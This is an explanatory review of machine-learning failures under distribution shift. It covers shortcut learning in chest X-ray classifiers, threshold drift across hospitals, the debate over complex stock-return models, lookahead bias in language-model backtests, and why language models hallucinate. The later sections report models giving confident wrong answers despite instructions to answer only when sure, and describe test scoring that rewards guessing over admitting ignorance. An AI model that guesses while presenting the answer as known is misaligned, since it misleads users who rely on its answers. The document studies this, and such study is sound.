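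DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical dataset for training networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH, and its 408 positive ones came from a public collection taken largely from figures in scientific papers. They made a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. They then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC fell from 0.992 on held-out images to 0.76 on the other dataset in one direction, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Since guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

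The ordinary test split could not have revealed this, because every positive test image came from the same source as the positive training images and had the same peculiarities. This was true even though the researchers had made sure that no patient appeared in both the training and test images.

The researchers looked for those peculiarities with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The researchers then edited images to check whether such features changed the output. In one test, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. For the negative one, the network's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which is a rise in probability from about one in a million to about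 50%. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the odds.

The networks had also learned something about the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another type of network to make negative images look positive, it changed the lungs in medically sensible ways and also altered the markers and borders. They nevertheless concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance.

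The gap was much the same for a smaller network and for a logistic regression on features from a network trained on everyday photographs. A model therefore doesn't have to be very expressive to learn a shortcut this obvious, at least when its inputs already include suitable image features.

DeGrave thought that clinical use of such detectors was "rare or nonexistent", according to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington. The most direct remedy is better data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports the idea that curation matters. It reports shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public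 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none of this kind in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### Thresholds and probabilities at the new hospital

A classifier flags a patient only when the score passes a threshold, which developers usually set on data from the training hospital. If every score were lower by the same amount at a new hospital, the ranking of patients and the AUC would stay the same, but many sick patients would score below the threshold.

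In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, the convolutional network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, fell much further for some conditions. For fluid in the lungs, sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8% (one case in 121), and the transformer found none. For an enlarged heart, the convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The network still ranked patients fairly well on both conditions, with AUCs above 0.82, so a new threshold could have recovered many of the missed cases.

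Confidence helped somewhat in spotting errors. At every hospital, correct warnings tended to be further above the threshold than false ones, and in a pair with one of each, the correct warning was further above it 61% to 69% of the time. Keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's warnings in Hanoi reduced the share that were false from 57% to 42%.

The same study also tested whether saliency maps could help detect a classifier's errors. DeGrave and colleagues had used such maps to find shortcuts across a whole dataset, but the maps did little to identify individual errors. Adding a measure of how strongly the map concentrated on the chest never raised the AUC for error detection by more than 0.011. False warnings were usually based on evidence in the chest too, so their maps looked as plausible as those of correct warnings.

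When a classifier moves to another hospital, its calibration can worsen for one disease and improve for another, and an average over all diseases would hide both changes. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested a network on Stanford's CheXpert images and then on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from another hospital. The network's calibration error rose from 10.0 to 18.1 percentage points for fluid around the lungs but fell from 8.0 to 2.2 for a collapsed lung. The network had been underconfident about collapsed lungs at Stanford, and the higher rate of the condition at the new hospital (5.9% of images instead of 3.5%) probably offset that error.

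Choosing a different network is unlikely to solve the problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several architectures across public datasets and found that none was consistently robust. The drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network, and scores that depend on a threshold fell much more than the AUC.

Some newer systems don't give the user a probability. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) examined models that take an image and a written question and answer in words. The answer depends partly on how the question is worded, and the usual ways of recalibrating a classifier don't apply because they need a numerical score.

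### Larger and more varied training data

More data from one hospital improves the ranking of patients but doesn't fix the threshold. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the manufacturer, Perceptra, describe a commercial system developed on 874,858 X-rays from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. At 13 other Thai hospitals, the mean AUC was 0.970, compared with 0.994 at Siriraj. Mean sensitivity fell from 92% to 82%, so the share of cases missed rose from about 8% to 18%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, sensitivity fell from 91% to 67%, though the AUC was still 0.983. Chamveha and colleagues attribute the missed cases to the fixed threshold.

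The loss is often small for other kinds of scan. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025. The AUC of a chest CT classifier fell from 0.91 on internal data to 0.90 on outside data, and that of a commercial prostate cancer system fell from 0.95 to 0.91. In a study of multiple sclerosis, variety in the training data seems to have made a large difference. A network trained with additional artificial images scored 0.933 on outside scans, compared with 0.836 for one trained without them.

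Even foundation models trained on broad data retain information about where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier, given these models' internal representations of chest X-rays, could identify the scanner's manufacturer out of 15 in 86% of cases and the institution out of 37 in 47%. The title of a study of tissue slides, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), states a similar conclusion.

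These results show that the models could use a shortcut, but not that they do. A model can encode an attribute without relying on it, as *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) notes. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site of a brain scan can be identified even from networks that have not yet been pretrained, so finding site information in a trained model is weak evidence that training put it there.

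### Evidence from use and the role of regulators

Most of these tests ran the classifiers on stored images, but Chamveha and colleagues also asked five radiologists who had used their system for more than two months to rate it. It scored 89 out of 100 for usability. They also report that the system agreed with radiologists in 93.6% of cases. But those cases came from Siriraj, the training hospital, and they counted it as agreement when the radiologist had to add to the system's findings. Neither result shows how patients fare when another hospital adopts the system.

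*Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* reports that a classifier for COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia was less accurate but still useful when moved from public datasets to a real hospital. The paper recommends trials at several hospitals before any routine use.

Regulators address part of this problem. European Union law requires manufacturers of medical devices, including software, to monitor them after sale. In the United States, nonbinding draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration in January 2025 advised developers of AI-enabled devices to use test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. It also discussed plans for monitoring performance in use. Even good results at several outside hospitals would not guarantee that the threshold suits another.

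### Reading a change in the score

A network can score lower at a new hospital without having used a shortcut, because the patients may be harder to diagnose or the labels may follow different rules. Zech and colleagues' software marked a Mount Sinai image as positive even if the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. DeGrave and colleagues checked for such an effect by counting only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

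Scores can also rise. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network had an average AUC of 0.893 in Hanoi, compared with 0.829 for the same conditions at the NIH. This is probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports and made more mistakes.

A model can score consistently across hospitals and still rely on a shortcut, because some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is often visible in X-rays labelled as positive. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that detects tubes could do well everywhere and still miss newly arrived patients who have no tube yet. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found a related weakness without changing hospitals. Models did worse when the researchers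 selected and reweighted patients so that the patients' earlier medical records no longer predicted the label.

Moving a classifier to another hospital is also a milder change than some others, because the disease stays the same. A shadow that indicates pneumonia in New York also indicates it in Indiana, even if the probability is different. Chapagai and colleagues therefore recommend that a hospital use a sample of its own labelled X-rays to reset a classifier's thresholds before using it.

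## Stock return prediction when markets change

Predicting share prices differs from detecting pneumonia on an X-ray because investors act on their predictions and so change the prices they are predicting. Suppose a pattern in past data implies that a share priced at 100 will reach 103 next month, while similar shares rise by about 1%. Traders who know the pattern buy at once and push the price towards 102. That leaves a gain of only about 1%, but a model trained on earlier years still predicts 3%.

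*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) studied 97 published predictors of stock returns. Trading on them earned 26% less after the original sample period ended and 58% less after publication.

The signal is also weak. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) reports that the best machine learning models reach an R² of only 1–2% when they predict the US market's return a month ahead. The usual monthly record is short too, with about 1,140 observations from 1926 to 2020, compared with the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR10. Many of the predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, change so slowly that their values are nearly the same from one month to the next.

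### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas described a general form of this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists estimated equations from past data and used them to predict the effects of new government policies. Lucas objected that these equations summarise decisions that depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so it can also change the equations.

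One of his examples was inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version, unemployment u depends on how far inflation π exceeds the rate that people expected, πᵉ (all in per cent):

u = 5 − 0.5 · (π − πᵉ)

If inflation has varied randomly around 2% for decades, people expect 2%, and past unemployment (u) and inflation (π) fit u = 6 − 0.5 · π exactly. A government might conclude that 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%. It does at first, but once people expect 6%, the relation becomes u = 8 − 0.5 · π, and unemployment returns to 5%. For a model that receives only inflation as an input, this is a concept shift, and more data from the old policy would only increase its confidence in the old equation.

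Here the intervention changes the relation itself, whereas in the warmer ocean example the ocean's real effect on the air stayed the same and the data didn't reveal it. Lucas accepted that the old equations could still forecast well in the short term. But to predict the effects of a new policy, he wanted economists to model the things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use those to work out how people would respond. That requires a correct theory of their behaviour.

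### Twelve thousand features, twelve months

One way to cope with changing markets is to train only on recent data. Forecasters who do this normally keep their models small, because a few months of noisy returns can't determine many parameters. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022; *Journal of Finance*, 2024) argues for large models instead.

The model starts with 15 standard predictors of the US market, including interest rates, inflation and the market's latest return. It turns these into thousands of "random Fourier features". Each feature multiplies the 15 predictors by random numbers, adds up the results and takes the sine or cosine of the sum. The forecast is a weighted sum of the features, so the model amounts to a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, trains that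 layer.

*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) describes a strategy that retrained a model each month and held an amount of the market in proportion to the model's forecast. The largest version had 12,000 features and trained on only the latest 12 months. The paper reports a Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the return) of 0.4 a year. The part of the return that market exposure didn't explain had a t-statistic of 2.9, well above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. A discussant's slides published by the Jacobs Levy Center (2022) add that the strategy reduced its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

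Holding the market produced a higher Sharpe ratio than the complex model did. The market's ratio from 1931 to 2020 was 0.51, according to Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. The case for the complex model therefore depends on the return it adds beyond the market's.

Kelly and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why more parameters than data points can help. A small model leaves out most of what drives returns, and a larger one approximates it better. But adding parameters usually makes the weights unstable. The instability is worst when the number of features equals the number of months, because only one set of weights then fits every month exactly, including the noise. With more features than months, infinitely many sets fit exactly. As the penalty shrinks to zero, ridge regression converges to the one with the smallest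 sum of squared weights, and adding features widens the range of sets that fit.

If a model is fitted to a single month in which the return is 1 and every feature equals 1, the smallest weights that fit are 1/P each, where P is the number of features. The sum of their squares is 1 with one feature and 0.01 with a hundred. The forecasts become steadier as the model grows, and in the theory the Sharpe ratio keeps rising. Kelly advises people to "use the largest P you can compute", but adds that this does not justify including arbitrary predictors.

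양 (2025) points out in *Virtue of Complexity*, a set of seminar slides from Seoul National University, that in theory the Sharpe ratio rises with model size only if the smaller models omit relevant signals. If a model already contains all of them, further complexity lowers the ratio. In practice, the gains also stop at about 50 features per month of training data, according to *Overparametrized models with posterior drift (2025)*.

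Steadier forecasts are not evidence of learning, either. Guo and colleagues consider the case in which the features have no predictive value at all. With P features, T months and P greater than T, the excess error of the unpenalised model is, under simplifying assumptions,

(variance of the noise) / (P/T − 1)

The error is ten times the noise variance when P/T is 1.1, equal to it when P/T is 2, and about a thousandth of it when P/T is 1,000. It falls as the model grows even though there is nothing to learn.

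### Nagel's objection

Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago doubted that anyone could learn to time the market from 12 months of data. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), he worked out how the unpenalised model uses that data.

Its forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 latest returns:

forecast = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + … + w₁₂ · r₁₂

The weights depend only on the predictors, and roughly measure how closely each past month's predictors resemble today's. Any linear regression can be written this way, so this is not a flaw in itself. With decades of data, the model could average the returns that followed similar conditions long ago, but with 12 months of data it can only draw on the last 12 returns.

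With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is about exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their predictors. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. Because the predictors change slowly, the latest months are usually the most similar to the current one, so their returns get the largest weights. The model therefore buys more after the market has risen, which traders call a momentum strategy. When the predictors are more volatile, the distances grow and the weights shrink, so the strategy holds less of the market. Nagel calls the combination "volatility-timed momentum".

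The original model also rescales its features within each 12-month window, and Nagel has no exact formula for the effect of this rescaling. Still, forecasts from an adjusted version of the similarity rule had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's forecasts.

He then built a simple strategy that behaves the same way. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the predictors. The table compares the two by information ratio, which is the part of the return that market exposure doesn't explain, divided by that part's volatility.

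| Data | Complex model | Simple strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Returns altered so that gains tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Predictors with most of their information removed | 0.228 | 0.388 |

For the second row, Nagel added an artificial component to the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. A model that learned from the returns should have started betting on reversals, or at least stopped betting on momentum. The complex model kept following recent returns and lost money, although the loss was only marginally significant.

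For the third row, he kept the real returns and randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in each predictor. The predictors still moved slowly and had changing volatility, but they lost most of their information about returns. The complex model did almost as well as before.

On the actual data, accounting for the simple strategy removed about two thirds of the complex model's unexplained return, and the remainder was not statistically significant. The model cut its holdings before recessions because it does so whenever the predictors become more volatile.

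An investor would have found no warning in the model's fit. Because the model has more features than months of training data, it reproduces all 12 training returns exactly, leaving no training errors from which to estimate the noise. A large forecast mostly means that recent returns were high and the predictors had varied little.

### The reply and the later exchanges

Brown (2025) reports in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* that at least six papers had challenged the original findings by August 2025. Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the challenges "have little bearing" on their theory or results.

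In response to Nagel, the researchers replaced the real predictors with artificial ones that moved just as slowly but had no connection with returns, and the model's performance disappeared. They argued that the performance should have survived if the model were only following recent returns. They also thought it unsurprising that the model failed when Nagel altered the returns but not the predictors. In their view, his simple strategy is a short summary of what the complex model had found.

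Nagel answered that their artificial predictors had constant volatility. This removed the volatility timing that his own test preserved, so a drop in performance was to be expected. He concedes that his test didn't remove all the information, since changes in volatility might help predict returns. On the altered returns, he points out that the model's inputs included the latest market return, which should have helped it notice reversals. The model also bet in the wrong direction, whereas one that had merely failed to learn would have earned nothing.

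A further dispute concerns the intercept, a constant that most regressions add to the forecast. Kelly and Malamud defend leaving it out, because a model with one tends to follow momentum. Critics who put it back found just that. Elmore and Strauss (2025) report that the forecasts of a heavily penalised model had a correlation of 97.5% with the average return of the past 12 months. Guo and colleagues compared the unpenalised model with the same average, and their Sharpe ratios show when each strategy worked:

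| Period | Holding the market | Past 12-month average | Complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The past average was a useful guide to returns before 1975 but not afterwards. The complex model lost its advantage at the same time, even though it was retrained every month.

When Guo and colleagues let the data choose the penalty, the procedure selected the largest available one in 48% of months. The median effective number of parameters, which accounts for the penalty, was about 2.5 out of a nominal 12,000. They also replaced the predictors with blocks from random other periods, and about two thirds of these versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the version with the real predictors. They attribute the success of the version without an intercept to features whose average isn't zero, which let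 the model use the past average return anyway.

Chen and colleagues, who include two of the original authors, have since shifted the argument to what poor results can prove. A large model trained on few data fits some noise, and this lowers its R² on new data. They compute a number L from the predictors alone that measures the minimum damage, and derive

true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

For example, if the measured R² is 0 and L is 0.25, the true R² is at least 20%. The paper reports a bound of about 20% for the US market, even though its models' measured R² was negative.

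That would be a remarkable amount of predictability, but it wouldn't help the 12-month model. The bound describes what someone who already knew the true relation could predict, and doesn't show how to find that relation. The derivation also assumes that the noise has constant variance and is independent of the predictors, whereas the volatility of real markets varies greatly.

The two sides agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had themselves suspected that the short-window model might be picking up momentum, and Nagel accepts that large models can be useful when there are enough data. They disagree about whether the model learned its strategy from the returns or whether its design imposed it. For the 12-month model, Nagel's tests make it much more likely that the design imposed the strategy.

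The case for large models is stronger when they compare many shares instead of timing one market. Each month then provides many observations, and Nagel thinks models trained on 360 months of such data probably learn something. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity (2026)* finds another way size can help there. As the number of candidate features grew very large, a model that used only a few of them eventually outperformed one that used them all.

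### Language models that remember the market

Traders test strategies on past data, which they call backtesting. A fair backtest uses only information that was available at the time. If a language model was trained on text up to 2024, that text probably included what happened to share prices in 2020.

*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) found such leakage when a model predicted companies' risks from earnings calls held before the COVID-19 pandemic and some of its answers mentioned the pandemic. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall exact values of economic and financial series from before their training cutoff. Instructing the models to ignore later information didn't prevent this. Hiding company names did little to help, because the models could often identify the company from context.

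*Profit Mirage* (2025) tested trading systems built on language models. Most had impressive backtested returns, which vanished when the test period came after the end of the model's training data.

A model can produce such a result with only a little memorization. If it has memorized the market's direction in one month out of ten and guesses at random in the rest, it is right 55% of the time. If rises and falls are equally common and equally large, betting on its answers gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.35, close to the 0.4 disputed in the debate over complexity.

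Testing only on later months removes the leak but leaves little data. The t-statistic of a strategy is roughly its yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a true ratio of 0.4 takes 25 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. One year of clean data can therefore expose a false claim of a very high Sharpe ratio, but it is too short to confirm a modest one. A drop in performance in the later months might also come from a change in the market rather than from removing the leak. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing models trained before and after the same months on those months.

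### Detecting a change and predicting one

How quickly a forecaster can detect a new regime depends on what has changed. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.8% in calm periods and 2.4% in crises, and a calm market has a 0.5% chance of entering a crisis on any day. One daily fall of 3% raises the probability that the market is in a crisis from 0.5% to about 46%, and a second raises it to about 99%.

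A change in the average return is much harder to detect. If the average drops from 0.8% to 0.3% a month and monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4%, it takes about 256 months of data, or 21 years, for the new average to differ from the old one by two standard errors. A forecasting rule can therefore be wrong for years before anyone can be sure that it has stopped working.

Predicting a change in advance is harder still. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, separates the damage done by a change of regime into two factors:

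extra error = (crisis share in use − crisis share in training) · (error in a crisis − error in calm)

If a model is wrong 45% of the time in calm markets and 55% of the time in crises, its error rate rises from 46% to 49% when crises go from 10% of the training data to 40% of the period of use.

Poudel studied ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. In each of 84 windows, five kinds of model trained on eight years of data and then predicted the direction of daily returns over the next two years. A classifier could tell crisis days from calm ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A penalty calculated from the actual share of crisis days in the test period had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the extra error. When Poudel calculated the penalty from training data alone, the correlation was 0.084, which is indistinguishable from zero.

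He concludes that crises are easy to recognise afterwards but can't be seen coming, though the numbers support this less firmly than it seems. His software labelled the crisis days from returns and recent volatility, and the classifier used much the same information, so a high score was almost guaranteed. The 0.729 also arises partly because the penalty and the extra error both contain the difference in crisis shares. The forecast that failed was crude, since it used the chance of entering a crisis the next day to estimate the share of crisis days over two years. With a 0.5% daily chance of entering a crisis and a 1.5% daily chance of leaving one, that share is 25% in the long run. A better forecast might have improved on 0.084.

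The conclusion is still plausible, because a record contains far more information about what crises are like than about when they start. Every day of a crisis adds data on how prices behave during one, but the whole crisis provides only one example of a start. With the same two daily chances, 2,000 trading days (about eight years) count as only four roughly independent blocks under Poudel's formula. Even a forecaster who knew that crises start once every five years on average would know only that the chance of one starting in any given month is about 1 in 60.

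Investors' behaviour makes the timing of crashes harder to learn. If a sign reliably predicted a crash next month, investors would sell today, and the crash would come early. They can't remove the high volatility that follows a crash by trading early, so that part of the pattern can last even when everybody knows about it.

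## Language models on questions beyond their training

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. AI agents have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Yet when GPT-6 Astra didn't know the answer to a factual question, it guessed about half the time, despite instructions to answer only if it was confident. Any explanation of why language models give confident wrong answers must therefore also allow for their success on problems new to them.

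### Unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects physics problems from specialists in many areas. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one problem starts from a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the solver must find the result in four dimensions by adapting the equations and solving them numerically.

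The researchers tested five agents, which are language models with software that lets them run programs. Each agent attempted all the problems once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each model was run only once, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance. Astra's result may understate its ability, because the only problem it failed when it had web search was a puzzle that no model solved and whose solution involves some wordplay. The researchers first marked several of its other answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

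Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as ones where known methods extend an existing result, so only the answers were new. The models did nearly as well without web search, so they had probably memorised much of the physics literature. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out that some answers leaked. The test shows that the best models can apply known methods to new cases, which the orbit network could not do when asked for forces. It doesn't show whether the models could detect their own errors, because a wrong answer and no answer both scored zero.

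### Facts that nobody can work out

A model can derive a physics result from what it already knows, but it can only guess a stranger's birthday if it never saw the date in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses facts like birthdays to explain why models make plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues start their argument with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the distribution of a huge collection of text. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be missing from the sample. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then be about people whose birthdays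 the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays from that source wrong.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and false ones. It counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The test set is half valid statements and half random false ones. Then

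share of false statements generated ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, V/E is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The last term, δ, measures a simple form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier is wrong half of the time, and the bound implies that nearly all the birthdays the model generates are false.

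The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so hallucinations would occur even with perfect data. But they are not inevitable, since a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also match the training text poorly, because the text states many facts that the program would not, so its δ would be large.

This kind of error doesn't require the model to be overconfident. If a well-calibrated model has never seen a person's birthday, it gives each day of the year a probability of about 0.3%. But to answer, it has to pick one date, and it words the answer the same way as one about Einstein's birthday. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The model's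 uncertainty was visible only when the three answers were compared.

### Why grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful, and this post-training could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance, for example, scores 0.1 points on average.

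Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 4 right. If each correct answer earns one point and errors carry no penalty, the guessing model scores 64 and the abstaining model scores 60. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the guessing model loses 108 points for its 36 errors and ends at −44, while the abstaining model still has 60.

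With a penalty of 3 and a probability p of being right, the average score for answering is

p − 3 · (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 75%. In general, a penalty of t / (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers state the threshold in each question and do so in the main tests of ability, not only in special tests for hallucination. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

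The calculation shows how a model can get the highest score, but not how much these tests have shaped actual models. Measurements of GPT-4 fit the idea that post-training affects calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly. The "hallucination rate" is

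wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

Of the questions a model didn't answer fully correctly, this rate is the share it answered wrongly, rather than declining or giving a partly correct answer. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50% (20 of 40), although only 25% of the answers it gave (20 of 80) are wrong.

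The rate doesn't directly measure overconfidence either. A model that is 60% confident in each of its answers and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its rate is 100% if it answers every question. The benchmark's overall score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident.

Many models answered far below that level in 2025. Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, the score for declining every question. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and answered 81% of the rest wrongly, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% right, but it answered only 26% of the rest wrongly, or about 22% of all questions. It therefore scored about −6, compared with −10 for GPT-5, although it got fewer than half as many questions right.

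The rates reported in the autumn of 2026 vary widely. In the table, the September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (all 2026).

| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
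| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

Models of similar capability can guess at very different rates. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the same score on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability in September, but GPT-6 Astra guessed little more than half as often. It also got 4 percentage points more of the questions right, so it was not just more reluctant to answer.

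Google's models changed even more. Gemini 3 Pro had led the factual benchmark with a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had a rate of 4% and equalled GPT-6 Astra on a later version of the general index. That comparison is slightly circular because the factual benchmark is one of the index's nine tests, so Argon's caution raised its general score. Excessive caution can also produce a low rate, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. But a model can guess rarely and still know a great deal. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score on the factual benchmark in October with a rate of only 11%.

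Knowing more doesn't stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra got more questions right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guessed on 59% of those it couldn't answer correctly. The September figures may come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 51% may not be real, but the differences between developers are much too large to come from a change of version. How often a model guesses therefore seems to depend mostly on how its developer trained it, as Kalai and colleagues' account would suggest, although these comparisons don't show which part of the training matters.

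### Easy questions asked again and again

A model can also get a question right once and wrong the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this by testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

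The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%, when a family of questions counted as solved only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants. Some fall is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. Among all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

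The best five models solved every family of questions at least once, so they had the ability to answer each kind but used it unreliably. A user who sees one correct answer can't assume the next will be correct. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved seeing something in a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

These figures don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd.

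Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, at 92.4%. Yet its guess rate was the second highest in the table above, after GPT-5.6 Sol's. Evidently, a model can be reliable on questions within its ability without being good at recognising those outside it.

### Reasoning on unfamiliar tasks

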